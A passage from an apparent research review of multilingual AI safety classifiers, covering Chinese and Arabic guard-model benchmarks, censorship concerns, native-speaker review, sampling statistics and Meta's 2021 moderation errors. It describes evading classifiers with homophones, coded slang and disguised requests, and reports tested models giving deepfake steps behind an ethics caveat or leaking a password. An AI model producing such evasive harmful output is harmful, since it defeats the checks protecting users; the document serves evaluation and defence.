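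Like the English average, Qwen3Guard's 85.1 uses the score from the better mode on each test. Loose mode does better on the two translated tests overall, but it scores 72.3 on PolST, where a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 75.8 because 61% of the prompts count as harmful.

WildGuard, ShieldGemma, the Nemotron classifier and the two Llama Guard models caught only about 3% to 12% of PolST's harmful prompts, judging by their F1 scores. The models may have failed to recognise dangerous falsehoods, or their policies may allow most of this text, but the scores don't show which.

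Qwen3Guard's lead on Chinese responses depends less on political content. On the three translated response tests, the largest Qwen3Guard model averages 84.3 in strict mode, while WildGuard, the next best, averages 76.1. Alibaba's translation system also produced multilingual training data for Qwen3Guard, so the style of the translated tests may give it an advantage.

### Questions first asked in Chinese

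Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, describe a test built specifically for Chinese guard models. Libra-Test contains 5,720 pairs of questions and answers from three sources:

- 1,262 pairs with harmful questions from an existing Chinese dataset;
- 1,467 pairs with Chinese questions that a language model wrote;
- 2,991 pairs translated from English tests.

Language models wrote the answers in the first two groups. Three people labelled each pair, and a safety expert confirmed the majority verdict.

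Averaged over the three groups, Llama Guard 3 was right in 39.6% of cases, Google's ShieldGemma in 44.0%, and ShieldLM, a guard model built on an earlier Qwen model, in 65.7%. Passing every answer would score 33.3% and flagging every answer would score 66.7%, so none of the three models beats flagging everything. Libra-Guard, which Chen and colleagues trained for Chinese, reached 86.8%.

ShieldLM's accuracy was 81.7% on the translated pairs, 62.0% on the synthetic ones and 53.4% on those from the Chinese dataset. A developer who tested it only on translations would have expected much better results than it achieved on the untranslated pairs. Part of the difference comes from how Chen and colleagues selected the pairs. They deliberately made the untranslated groups harder by keeping only pairs that two language models had labelled differently, and they did not filter the translations this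 way. The harder pairs were still answerable, since GPT-4o was right on 88.6% of those from the Chinese dataset.

Libra-Guard scored 86.0% on the same group, but this is less impressive because Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned it on other questions from that dataset, with similar wording and topics.

XSafety started from Chinese text, but its developers manually removed sentences tied to Chinese culture so that the test would suit all ten of its languages, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024). A good score on XSafety's Chinese prompts therefore gives little information about harms that occur mainly in China.

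### Messages from a Chinese platform

*ChineseHarm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 real user messages from the violation records of one of China's largest social platforms, divided equally between gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illegal advertising. Another 1,000 harmless texts came from Alpaca-Chinese, a dataset of chatbot answers. Three native speakers checked the existing labels, but only one checked each text, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

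The researchers tested only general language models, not guard models. Each model had to classify a text as one of the five violations or as harmless. The table gives the average F1 across the six classes, with and without a set of rules that the annotators wrote while checking the messages.

| Model | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.78 |
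| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training for the task | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training for the task | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The rules raised GPT-4o's F1 for illegal advertising from 0.53 to 0.75. The messages and the model stayed the same, so GPT-4o's Chinese was already good enough for the higher score. It had lacked information about what such advertisements look like and what the platform forbids. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

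These scores cannot be converted into false-negative rates, because a model that labels a fraudulent message as illegal advertising gets the class wrong but still flags it as harmful. The harmless texts also make false alarms hard to measure, because a polished chatbot answer looks little like a social media message. A classifier could learn to recognise the chatbot style and still flag many ordinary messages between friends.

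Liu and colleagues note that other Chinese tests, such as ChineseSafe and SafetyBench, cover more kinds of harm but include some text that Chinese platforms allow. They argue that most guard models focus on English and on AI systems' answers, while Chinese platforms also have to control what users post to each other.

### Homophones, coded slang and Cantonese

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so writers can replace a sensitive word with one that sounds like it. In a well-known joke about censorship, people write 河蟹 ("river crab") for 和谐 ("harmony"), the official euphemism for removing posts. Readers can recognize the intended word by its sound, but a classifier receives different characters, and often different tokens, so it has to learn the connection from examples.

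Characters that look alike cause a similar problem. Coded slang is also difficult because its meaning can change after the classifier is trained. A classifier can miss harmful text if it wasn't trained on the coded meaning, or flag people using a word in its ordinary sense if it links the word too strongly to the coded one.

Liu and colleagues generated synthetic messages with and without disguised wording, and their small models did better on the platform's messages when trained on the disguised examples. The benefit will fade as people invent new expressions, unless the developer keeps adding examples of them.

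Traditional characters and Cantonese can also lower accuracy if a classifier was trained mostly on Mandarin in simplified characters. The usual Cantonese word for "not" is 唔, where Mandarin uses 不, so a classifier that has not learned 唔 could treat a warning as an instruction. The size of the effect on guard models is unknown because none of the scores above is for Cantonese or for traditional characters alone, and Astroware reports HaloGuard's error rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean as one group.

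### Categories based on Chinese law

Qwen3Guard has a category called "politically sensitive topics". Despite the broad name, the Qwen team defines it as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, with a risk of public deception or social harm. The closest of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories is elections. A false story about a government's conduct in a past war might therefore violate Qwen3Guard's policy without fitting any of Llama Guard 4's categories.

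*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows Chinese law more closely. Its guard model uses 31 categories based on China's online content rules, generative AI measures and Civil Code. The categories fall into five groups: violations of "Core Socialist Values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the safety needs of particular services.

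CHILLGuard has an F1 of 89.8 on its developers' own test of 51,745 items. The second-best model, Qwen3Guard in strict mode, has an F1 of about 77.4, calculated from CHILLGuard's published relative improvement of 15.92%. The comparison favours CHILLGuard because the same process produced its training data and the test.

The test also contains little unaltered text from real users. Yu and colleagues collected 46,742 prompts from working AI services in China, but used most of them only as examples for writing new prompts. They kept 3,697 originals across the training and test data, and 3,100 of those were harmless, so the test can contain at most 597 harmful prompts in their original wording. An uncensored language model produced other prompts by adapting posts from Weibo, X and Quora.

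Language models also assigned the labels. Four models from Chinese organisations, including a Qwen model, voted on whether each text was safe, and DeepSeek-V3.2 broke ties. The score therefore measures how well CHILLGuard reproduces these models' interpretation of Chinese rules. A Chinese lawyer or regulator might interpret the rules differently.

### Rules from thirteen jurisdictions

*BabelSafe* applied a similar idea to 13 countries. GPT-5 extracted rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines in their original languages. Five documents from mainland China yielded 157 rules in 29 categories, while a Turkish draft bill yielded ten. The Arabic rules come from two Saudi documents, so they reflect Saudi policy, not the law of Arabic-speaking countries in general.

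Some of the rules concern the conduct of AI companies. For example, they class a request for help hiding a legally required label on AI-generated content as unsafe. The English rules draw partly on an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a category based on a government document can outlast the policy behind it.

For each rule, language models wrote plain requests that break it and then disguised versions that resemble ordinary professional enquiries. They also wrote harmless requests on the same subjects. Five language models labelled the requests, and the developers kept a request only if at least four agreed. In a check of 20 disguised requests per language, individual annotators matched the final label 85.5% of the time in Chinese and 83.0% in Arabic.

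The table gives results across all the languages, in percent. The last two models were given the relevant rule, while the others used their own policies.

| Guard model | Plain violations caught | Disguised violations caught | Harmless requests flagged, disguised set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| PolyGuard | 67 | 21 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, with rule | 94 | 72 | 0 |
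| BabelGuard 7B, with rule | 99 | 97 | 19 |

Qwen3Guard's policy contains no duty to label AI-generated content, so the model is not designed to flag requests to avoid labeling. Its 4% result shows that a guard model with a general policy cannot enforce these regulations. The result gives little information about how well the model understands Chinese or Arabic, and it does not mean that the model would miss 96% of harmful requests in those languages.

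BabelGuard, which the same researchers trained on BabelSafe's rules, has almost the same F1 in Chinese and Arabic. It scores 0.90 in both languages on disguised requests, and 0.66 in Chinese and 0.64 in Arabic on responses. The researchers also drew its training data from the rules in each language's documents, so these figures do not predict how well it would perform under a new law.

### Legal compliance and censorship

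Local categories are useful to companies because a chatbot offered to the public in China has to follow Chinese rules. If a classifier ignores those rules, the company has to build another filter. Some of the rules protect people from ordinary harms. Gambling, for example, is illegal in mainland China, and Liu and colleagues made it one of their main categories because it causes financial loss and addiction. Qwen3Guard has no separate category for gambling, although it may count some of it as non-violent illegal activity.

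A written category also lets outsiders see what a classifier is supposed to block. If a developer put political speech under a vague heading such as "harmful content", it would be harder for a customer to find out that the classifier was meant to block it.

The objection is that a safety classifier can carry state censorship into places where the state's rules do not apply. A category defined by "Core Socialist Values" can include harmless criticism of the government. Even Qwen3Guard's narrower definition depends on who decides what is demonstrably false. The Chinese government suppresses discussion of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a classifier whose labels followed the official position could flag an accurate account of them as misinformation. PolST scores do not show whether Qwen3Guard does this, because they measure agreement with the Qwen team's own labels.

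The problem is harder to detect when language models label the data. If the models that vote on a text have learned to avoid the same political subjects, they may all label it unsafe even though no person decided that it should be. Their high agreement would then look like evidence that the labels are good.

Qwen3Guard's licence lets companies anywhere use it, including in Taiwan. Because it labels unsafe text by category, a customer could ignore the flags for politically sensitive topics and keep those for violence or self-harm. Some political text might still be flagged under "unethical acts", a separate category that includes extremism and some misinformation.

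Supplying the rules with each request is a more flexible solution. BabelSafe tested this by leaving 10% of the rules out of BabelGuard's initial training. The model caught 56% of disguised requests that broke these rules when it wasn't given the relevant rule, and 72% when it was. False alarms in the disguised set fell from 6% to 4%. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, also tests whether a verdict changes when the applicable rule does.

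With this design, a company could use one classifier in several countries and publish the rules for each. The company would still have to choose the rules, and the classifier could enforce a ban on political criticism in the same way as a ban on fraud. The model also misses many violations even when it has the rule. BabelGuard's recall was only 42% for responses that broke the excluded rules.

### A small classifier for Singapore

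Some developers build a classifier for one place instead of adapting a global one. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation model for Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in the same message. The model covers English, Chinese and Malay, and partly covers Tamil. An existing multilingual embedding model turns each message into an embedding, and a small classifier then assigns categories of harm and levels of severity. The developers train only the classifier, so they need less data and computing power than they would for a large guard model.

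Across 17 datasets, LionGuard 2 had a higher F1 than the commercial and open-source systems its developers tested. The datasets are tests adapted to Singapore and public tests in English, so the result does not show that LionGuard 2 works better on Chinese from the mainland, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The result does suggest that a small model with local training data can compete with much larger ones on the kind of text it was built for.

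## What native speakers check in synthetic data and predictions

Human reviewers catch harmful text that automated checks let through. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on 800 Japanese responses from two language models. The reviewers found 111 responses unacceptable, and the judge had accepted 59 of those. Native speakers can find similar mistakes in a safety classifier's training data and predictions, but only if they read enough of the right items.

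### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore led the exercise, and government AI bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, but not in Arabic. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third, unnamed model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in the language then judged the same responses. Most languages had few reviewers, and Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu had one each.

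The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer. Some of these disagreements may be about refusals rather than safety. In French, for example, they disagreed about acceptability in 3% of cases and about refusals in 8%.

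The table shows the Japanese results for prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable to the reviewers | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable to the reviewers but accepted by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to the reviewers but rejected by the judge | 0 | 0 |

The judge agreed with the reviewers about acceptability in 90% of cases for one model and 95% for the other, but it missed 49% and 63% of their unacceptable responses. Most responses were acceptable, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would agree with the reviewers most of the time. The reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. The Japanese team recommends hiding the verdicts in future tests.

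The judge most often went wrong when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. One model, asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission, listed the steps and added a short passage on ethics. The judge accepted the response because it discussed ethics. In a French test, the judge classified a model as having kept a password secret, even though the model had declined to reveal it and then said it was "not" Delta012, which was the password.

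Other errors depended more on the language. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only at the start of a response, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" can seem impolite. It also gave different verdicts on two equivalent stories about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The man had a Western name in one story and an Afghan name in the other.

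The models and the judge date from early 2025 or before, so newer judges may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Translations that pass automated checks

Automated checks can also give conflicting results about the quality of translated data. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English tests into 11 languages, including Arabic and Chinese, mostly with GPT-5-mini. The translations passed format checks, but another program then detected that 1.2% of the items were still in English.

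A different language model, Gemma 3 12B, then compared the translations with their English originals and judged that 99.6% had kept the intent or, for mathematics problems, the content. But the translations did much worse when the same model classified each version of the safety prompts separately as harmful or harmless. Of the prompts it considered harmful in English, it labelled 8.1% harmless in Arabic and 5.4% harmless in Chinese.

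Bad translations probably explain only part of this change. Gemma matched the original labels for only 88.7% of the English prompts, so it makes many mistakes even without translation. It matched 86.0% in Arabic and 86.9% in Chinese. Al Sahili and colleagues do not yet have the human judgements needed to separate the judge's errors from the translator's. They have published the prompts whose labels changed, so native speakers have a short list to start with.

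XSafety, a safety test in ten languages, had much more human checking. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, collected 2,800 prompts, most of them Chinese, and produced the other language versions in four steps:

1. Google Translate made a first version.
2. Professional translators proofread it and changed 15.5% of the translations.
3. In a second round of proofreading, they changed another 3.4%.
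4. The researchers inspected a random 10% of the data, and more than 99% of it passed.

The proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents per translation. The second round of changes suggests that a single reading misses errors, though some of the changes may have been matters of taste. The faulty translations in MultiJail show that data described as human-translated can also contain errors.

Wang and colleagues also asked the translators to adapt any sentence that did not express the same harm in the other culture. This makes the labels more accurate, but the Arabic and Chinese versions of a prompt may then differ slightly in content. A difference between a classifier's scores in the two languages could come partly from these changes.

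### Five questions about synthetic data

Native speakers who review synthetic data can take these questions in order:

1. Does the text sound natural?
2. Does it keep the intended meaning and harm?
3. Is the label correct where the text will be used?
4. Is the text in the right dialect and script?
5. What is missing from the dataset?

Text can be accurate and still sound unnatural. In *FanarGuard*'s guidelines for rating translations, "It is raining a lot" rendered as "There is too much water from the sky" scores 3 out of 5. Three annotators used these guidelines to rate 200 Arabic question-and-answer pairs. The developers chose pairs on cultural subjects because differences in translation are easier to notice there.

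Reviewers should compare synthetic text with what people type, and leave in the slang and spelling mistakes of real users. The joint exercise used formal Farsi prompts, although many people may write to chatbots in a substantially different, informal style. Small spelling details matter too. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages and varieties, removed the vowel marks from its Arabic dialect text after feedback from native speakers. Everyday Arabic writing usually omits these marks.

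A fluent translation can lose the harmful intent. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "to copy" and sounds harmless. The label "harmful" may then be wrong, but a reviewer who sees only the Malay text would notice nothing odd, so reviewers also need to see the original or a description of what the model was supposed to write.

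Naturalness and intent need separate scores. Zhang and colleagues used a single five-point scale for both. On that scale, an overly formal version of a casual prompt scores 3 or 4, and a grammatical translation that loses some of the meaning scores 2 or 3. A score of 3 could therefore mean either that the text is merely stiff or that its label may be wrong.

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), a paper on finding serious errors in English-to-German translations, provides a useful checklist: toxic language, health and safety risks, names, negation, and numbers or units. The paper prompts language models to report no error when they are uncertain. Human reviewers of safety data should instead mark doubtful items for a second opinion.

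The correct label can depend on the country even if the translation is perfect. The Cantonese reviewer in the joint exercise applied the law and norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was no longer a valid test there. Reviewers should choose a label before they see the existing one, and write down which country's standards they applied.

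Text in the wrong dialect can seem fine to someone who speaks a related variety. For the joint exercise, a native speaker had to heavily correct machine translations into Cantonese because the system often mixed in Mandarin and simplified characters. A Mandarin speaker might have found those sentences natural. A reviewer who knows only Modern Standard Arabic cannot tell whether a supposedly Moroccan message uses words Moroccans would choose.

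Because reading a sample does not show what the whole dataset lacks, developers can give reviewers the list of harm categories and ask which local forms of each are missing, such as a scam that is common in Egypt, a slur in Moroccan Arabic or a new Chinese code word for drugs. Reviewers can also say whether the data includes Arabic in Latin letters or messages that mix languages. They can then write the missing examples, both harmful and harmless.

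### Choosing and instructing the reviewers

Reviewers should have grown up with the variety they review, because a native speaker of Arabic may not be able to judge an insult used in Baghdad or Casablanca. For example, two Egyptian experts labelled the prompts in AraSafe, although some of the people who wrote them were Syrian. Developers should record where each reviewer grew up and which varieties and scripts they use, so that others can see which parts of the data had a suitable reviewer.

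Native speakers don't necessarily know about the type of harm they are reviewing. They can explain what a message about chemicals means, but may not know whether a recipe in it would work. *BabelSafe* asked annotators whether a text broke a particular legal rule, but selected them by their first or main language and their approval rate on earlier tasks, neither of which tests knowledge of the law.

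Language models produced BabelSafe's labels, and individual annotators agreed with them in 81.6% of cases overall and 72.6% of cases for responses. The disagreements could come from wrong labels, unclear rules or annotators who misunderstood the law. For specialised subjects, a native speaker could explain slang and tone, and a subject expert could then decide whether the content is dangerous.

Reviewers also need written guidelines with examples, especially for mixed cases. In the joint exercise, one model responded to a Cantonese prompt by explaining how to make a fake video of a public figure, and added a warning. The reviewer accepted the response because the guidelines seemed to require it, but found the rule questionable. In other languages, reviewers rejected responses that combined a warning with harmful advice, and counted the judge's acceptance of them as an error. Some of the differences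 between languages may therefore come from how reviewers read the guidelines.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, gave 18 bilingual annotators definitions and examples of four labels: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. The annotators checked 3,000 responses, a 5% sample balanced across languages, models and types of harm. More than one person labelled some responses, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The experts in SalamahBench also double-labelled only some prompts.

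Having two reviewers label each item helps only if they work separately. If they disagree because one has misread the text, a third person can decide. If a Lebanese and a Saudi reviewer disagree because their countries have different rules, choosing one answer would hide a real difference, so the dataset should keep both labels and record the country for each. If they disagree because the guidelines are unclear, the developer should rewrite the guidelines and ask the reviewers to label the affected items again.

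Review spreadsheets can introduce errors. The native speakers who corrected translations for *Global PIQA* in shared spreadsheets sometimes swapped rows by accident or typed into the wrong cell. At first, some changed the English source to match a faulty translation instead of correcting the translation. Locking the source text and giving every item a permanent number would prevent most of these mistakes.

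The work also exposes reviewers to disturbing text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) warned its annotators in advance that the material might be harmful. A warning lets people decline the job but does not reduce what they read once they accept it. Developers can also let reviewers refuse certain categories, limit the hours spent on the worst material and offer psychological support. Each dialect needs several reviewers to share the work, because a project's only Moroccan reviewer would have to read all the harmful Moroccan text.

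### How many items to check

Checking a few hundred random items can show whether a dataset has many errors. Suppose a native speaker checks 300 random Arabic examples and finds no wrong labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a reviewer finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives approximately the same limit.

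Now suppose the reviewer checks 400 items and finds 12 errors, a rate of 3%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.03, n is 400 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so in a dataset of 100,000 examples, between 1,700 and 5,200 would probably be wrong.

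The limits apply only to the group that was sampled. If the 300 Arabic examples include 60 from each of five dialects, finding no errors in the Moroccan ones shows only that the Moroccan error rate is below about 5%. For *When Safety Speaks a Language*, annotators checked 100 translated prompts in each language and approved about 97% on average. If three of the 100 prompts in a language had errors, the true error rate for that language could be from 1.0% to 8.5%.

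These calculations also assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, finding none in 300 items shows that the error rate is below about 2%.

*BabelSafe* had ten people label each of 20 items for each language and type of text. This shows how much people disagree about those 20 items, but gives little information about the rest of the dataset. The same 200 judgements would have been enough to have two people label each of 100 items.

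### How much reviewers agree

Two reviewers would agree on some items by chance, so the share of items on which they agree can be misleading. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two reviewers label 200 Arabic messages as follows.

| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

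They agree on 170 of the 200 messages, or 85%. Each reviewer calls 47.5% of the messages unsafe and 52.5% safe, so by chance they would agree on 0.475² + 0.525², or about 50%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Now suppose unsafe messages are rare. The reviewers agree that two messages are unsafe and 168 are safe, and again disagree about 15 in each direction. They still agree on 85% of the messages, but kappa falls to 0.04. Each reviewer flags 17 messages, but only two messages are flagged by both.

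LLM judges show the same pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to judge the same responses in English, Arabic and four other languages. For Arabic responses about regulated subjects such as finance, or about automated decisions, the models gave the same safety verdict 79% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. For Arabic responses about violence and other obvious harms, alpha was 0.60.

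A high kappa does not prove that the labels are correct. Two reviewers from the same city may misunderstand another dialect in the same way, and both may label a local harm safe if the guidelines leave it out.

### Reviewing flagged, passed and borderline messages

Once a classifier is in use, reviewers can check its predictions in three groups: messages it flagged, messages it passed, and messages with scores close to the threshold. Suppose a classifier with a false-negative rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5% screens 100,000 Arabic messages, of which 1% are harmful.

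| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 4,950 | 5,650 |
| Passed | 300 | 94,050 | 94,350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 flagged messages would contain about 124 harmful ones and 876 false alarms, which is more than enough to see which harmless expressions the classifier wrongly flags. A random sample of 1,000 passed messages would contain only about three harmful ones. To find 100 harmful messages this way, reviewers would have to read more than 31,000 passed messages.

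Three misses in 1,000 messages are also too few to measure the false-negative rate. The true number of misses among all the passed messages could plausibly be between about 60 and 820. Even if the developer knew that the classifier had caught exactly 700 harmful messages, the false-negative rate could be between about 8% and 54%.

Reviewers can find more misses by sampling where misses are likely. Suppose the 5,000 passed messages with the highest scores contain 200 of the 300 misses. A random sample of 500 from this group would contain about 20 misses, while a random sample of 500 from all passed messages would contain one or two. Developers can also select passed messages that users have reported, that contain local expressions suggested by native speakers, or that a second classifier would have flagged. These can include harmful messages that the first classifier scored very low.

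A targeted sample shows what kinds of harm the classifier misses, but the developer needs a random sample to estimate how many harmful messages it misses. In the example, 20 of the 500 targeted messages (4%) are misses, while the true share among all passed messages is 0.3%. Reviewers could read another 500 messages, chosen at random from the 89,350 with lower scores. Even if they found no misses, that group could still contain up to about 530.

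Reviewers should not know what the classifier decided. Developers should hide the scores and mix flagged and passed messages, since separate lists would reveal the decisions.

The right correction depends on where the errors are. In the example, lowering the threshold enough to flag the 5,000 highest-scoring passed messages would catch another 200 harmful ones and reduce the false-negative rate from 30% to 10%. But it would also flag 4,800 more harmless messages, 24 for every extra harmful one caught, and raise the false-positive rate from 5% to almost 10%.

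Lowering the threshold further to catch the last 100 misses would probably flag many more harmless messages. If those misses have something in common, such as Moroccan slang, adding training examples is a better solution. If the false alarms involve particular words, the developer can add harmless examples that contain them. The developer should keep some of the reviewed messages out of the training data to test whether the change has worked on messages the classifier has not seen.

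### Cost, subjectivity and LLM judges

People cannot review all the synthetic data that developers produce. Reading PolyGuard's 1.47 million translated training examples at one a minute would take about 24,500 hours. Checking a sample of 400 would take less than seven hours for each language. BabelSafe's developers paid annotators $12 an hour. At that rate, and at one message a minute, having two people label each of 1,000 messages would cost $400, not counting the time needed to resolve disagreements. Experts in law or chemistry, and reviewers in countries with higher wages, would cost much more.

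Native-speaker review is partly subjective. Korean reviewers in the joint exercise often disagreed about borderline cases, and the same reviewer sometimes gave a different answer the second time. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, and the rest to differences between reviewers.

Labels from LLM judges are also subjective. In the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the English responses on regulated subjects and automated decisions unsafe, on the grounds that language models should not give such advice. The other judges labeled far more of them safe. A developer who uses only one of these models gets consistent labels, but they depend on that model's policy.

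The best recent evidence for LLM judges comes from *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of attacks on language models in Indian languages. Native speakers and an LLM judge labelled the same responses as safe or unsafe, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, higher than the 0.70 between the two reviewers in the invented example. The native speakers and the judge used the same written policy, so the result shows that a model can apply a policy much as people do, but not that the policy suits the country.

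Other results are weaker. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o and human annotators had an average kappa of 0.64. This rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as smaller errors, so borderline cases explain only a little of the disagreement. For Chinese, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between a judge and one native speaker, who compared the quality of about 100 pairs of responses, not their safety. The native speaker could not see the judge's verdicts.

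LLM judges may be good enough to rank systems even if they make many errors. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare ways of making language models safer in ten languages, including Arabic and Chinese. When GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 judged the same answers, they ranked the methods consistently with GPT-4o. But a judge that missed half the harmful answers from every system would still rank the systems correctly while reporting half the true rate of harm.

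A more advanced model is not always a better judge. In 2023, Wang and colleagues examined 100 responses on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed. ChatGPT was right about 76 of them, mainly because GPT-4 had flagged 70 safe responses as unsafe. Both models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason to check each new judge against human labels before relying on it.

The comparison should also be in the language the developer needs the judge for. None of the studies of LLM judges in this section tested one against native speakers of an Arabic dialect. HaloGuard's checking model failed badly in Amharic, so good results in Hindi or standard Chinese may not carry over to Moroccan Arabic or Cantonese.

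Judges can still save reviewers time. In the Japanese test, the reviewers rejected every response that the judge rejected, although seeing its verdicts may have led them to reject more. A judge like this could search the messages that a classifier passed for likely misses. But it accepted more than half of the responses that the reviewers found unacceptable, so native speakers would also have to read a random sample of the messages it accepts.

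## Moderation errors recorded on deployed platforms

When a safety classifier on a social media platform makes a mistake, people can lose posts or accounts, or see threats that the platform should have removed. Reports from working platforms describe these consequences, which benchmarks do not measure, but rarely show whether the classifier caused the error. A platform may remove a harmless Arabic post because its rules are too broad, because its classifier mislabeled the text, or because a moderator did not know the dialect.

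Elswah (2024) explains in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* that software and people usually share the work of moderation. A classifier first scores how likely each post is to break a rule. If the likelihood is very high, the system can remove the post or show it to fewer people. If the score is inconclusive, a moderator decides. Outsiders see only that the post is gone. The company has the score, the moderator's decision and the posts that nobody removed, so only the company can calculate an error rate.

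### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms in May 2021

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into a war between Israel and Hamas. Many Arab users complained that Meta was removing pro-Palestinian posts from Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR. The findings appeared on September 22, 2022, in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, by Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen.

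BSR found that Meta wrongly removed content and left harmful content online in both Arabic and Hebrew. It wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic, while internal interviews and documents indicated that it more often left harmful content online in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

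BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the wrongful removals in Arabic. The Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, partly because they learned from the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand the dialect or its context. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers were more likely to understand Hebrew posts. BSR considered these explanations likely but did not test the classifiers on different dialects.

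Other errors did not involve a classifier. An employee of a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from Meta's search results, although Instagram and Facebook users had been using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. The number of cases for review also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. Wrongful removals could add strikes to an account, which made its posts less visible. The strikes stayed if the user did not appeal.

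One group of users can have more wrongful removals per user than another even when the classifier's false-positive rate is the same for both. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 users, and the classifier wrongly removes 1% of the harmless posts in each. If people in the first group write ten harmless posts each and people in the second write five, the first group loses 10,000 posts and the second loses 5,000, so the first loses twice as many per user.

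BSR published no error rates. It considered Meta's data too unreliable to publish in detail, and there was no data on how much of the content in Israel and the Palestinian territories broke the rules. It found no intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently.

### Meta's promises and what it delivered

Three of BSR's 21 recommendations directly concerned classifiers and dialects. BSR wanted Meta to get a Hebrew classifier working, assess whether to build a dialect-specific Arabic classifier, and send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. The table shows the progress Meta reported in Meta (2022), Meta (2023), Meta (2024) and Meta (2025).

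| Date | Hebrew classifier | Dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Routing by Arabic dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Launched | Experiments begun | Assessing feasibility |
| June 30, 2023 | Complete | Complete | In progress |
| June 30, 2024 | No further update | No further update | In progress |
| June 30, 2025 | No further update | No further update | Complete; launched November 2024 |

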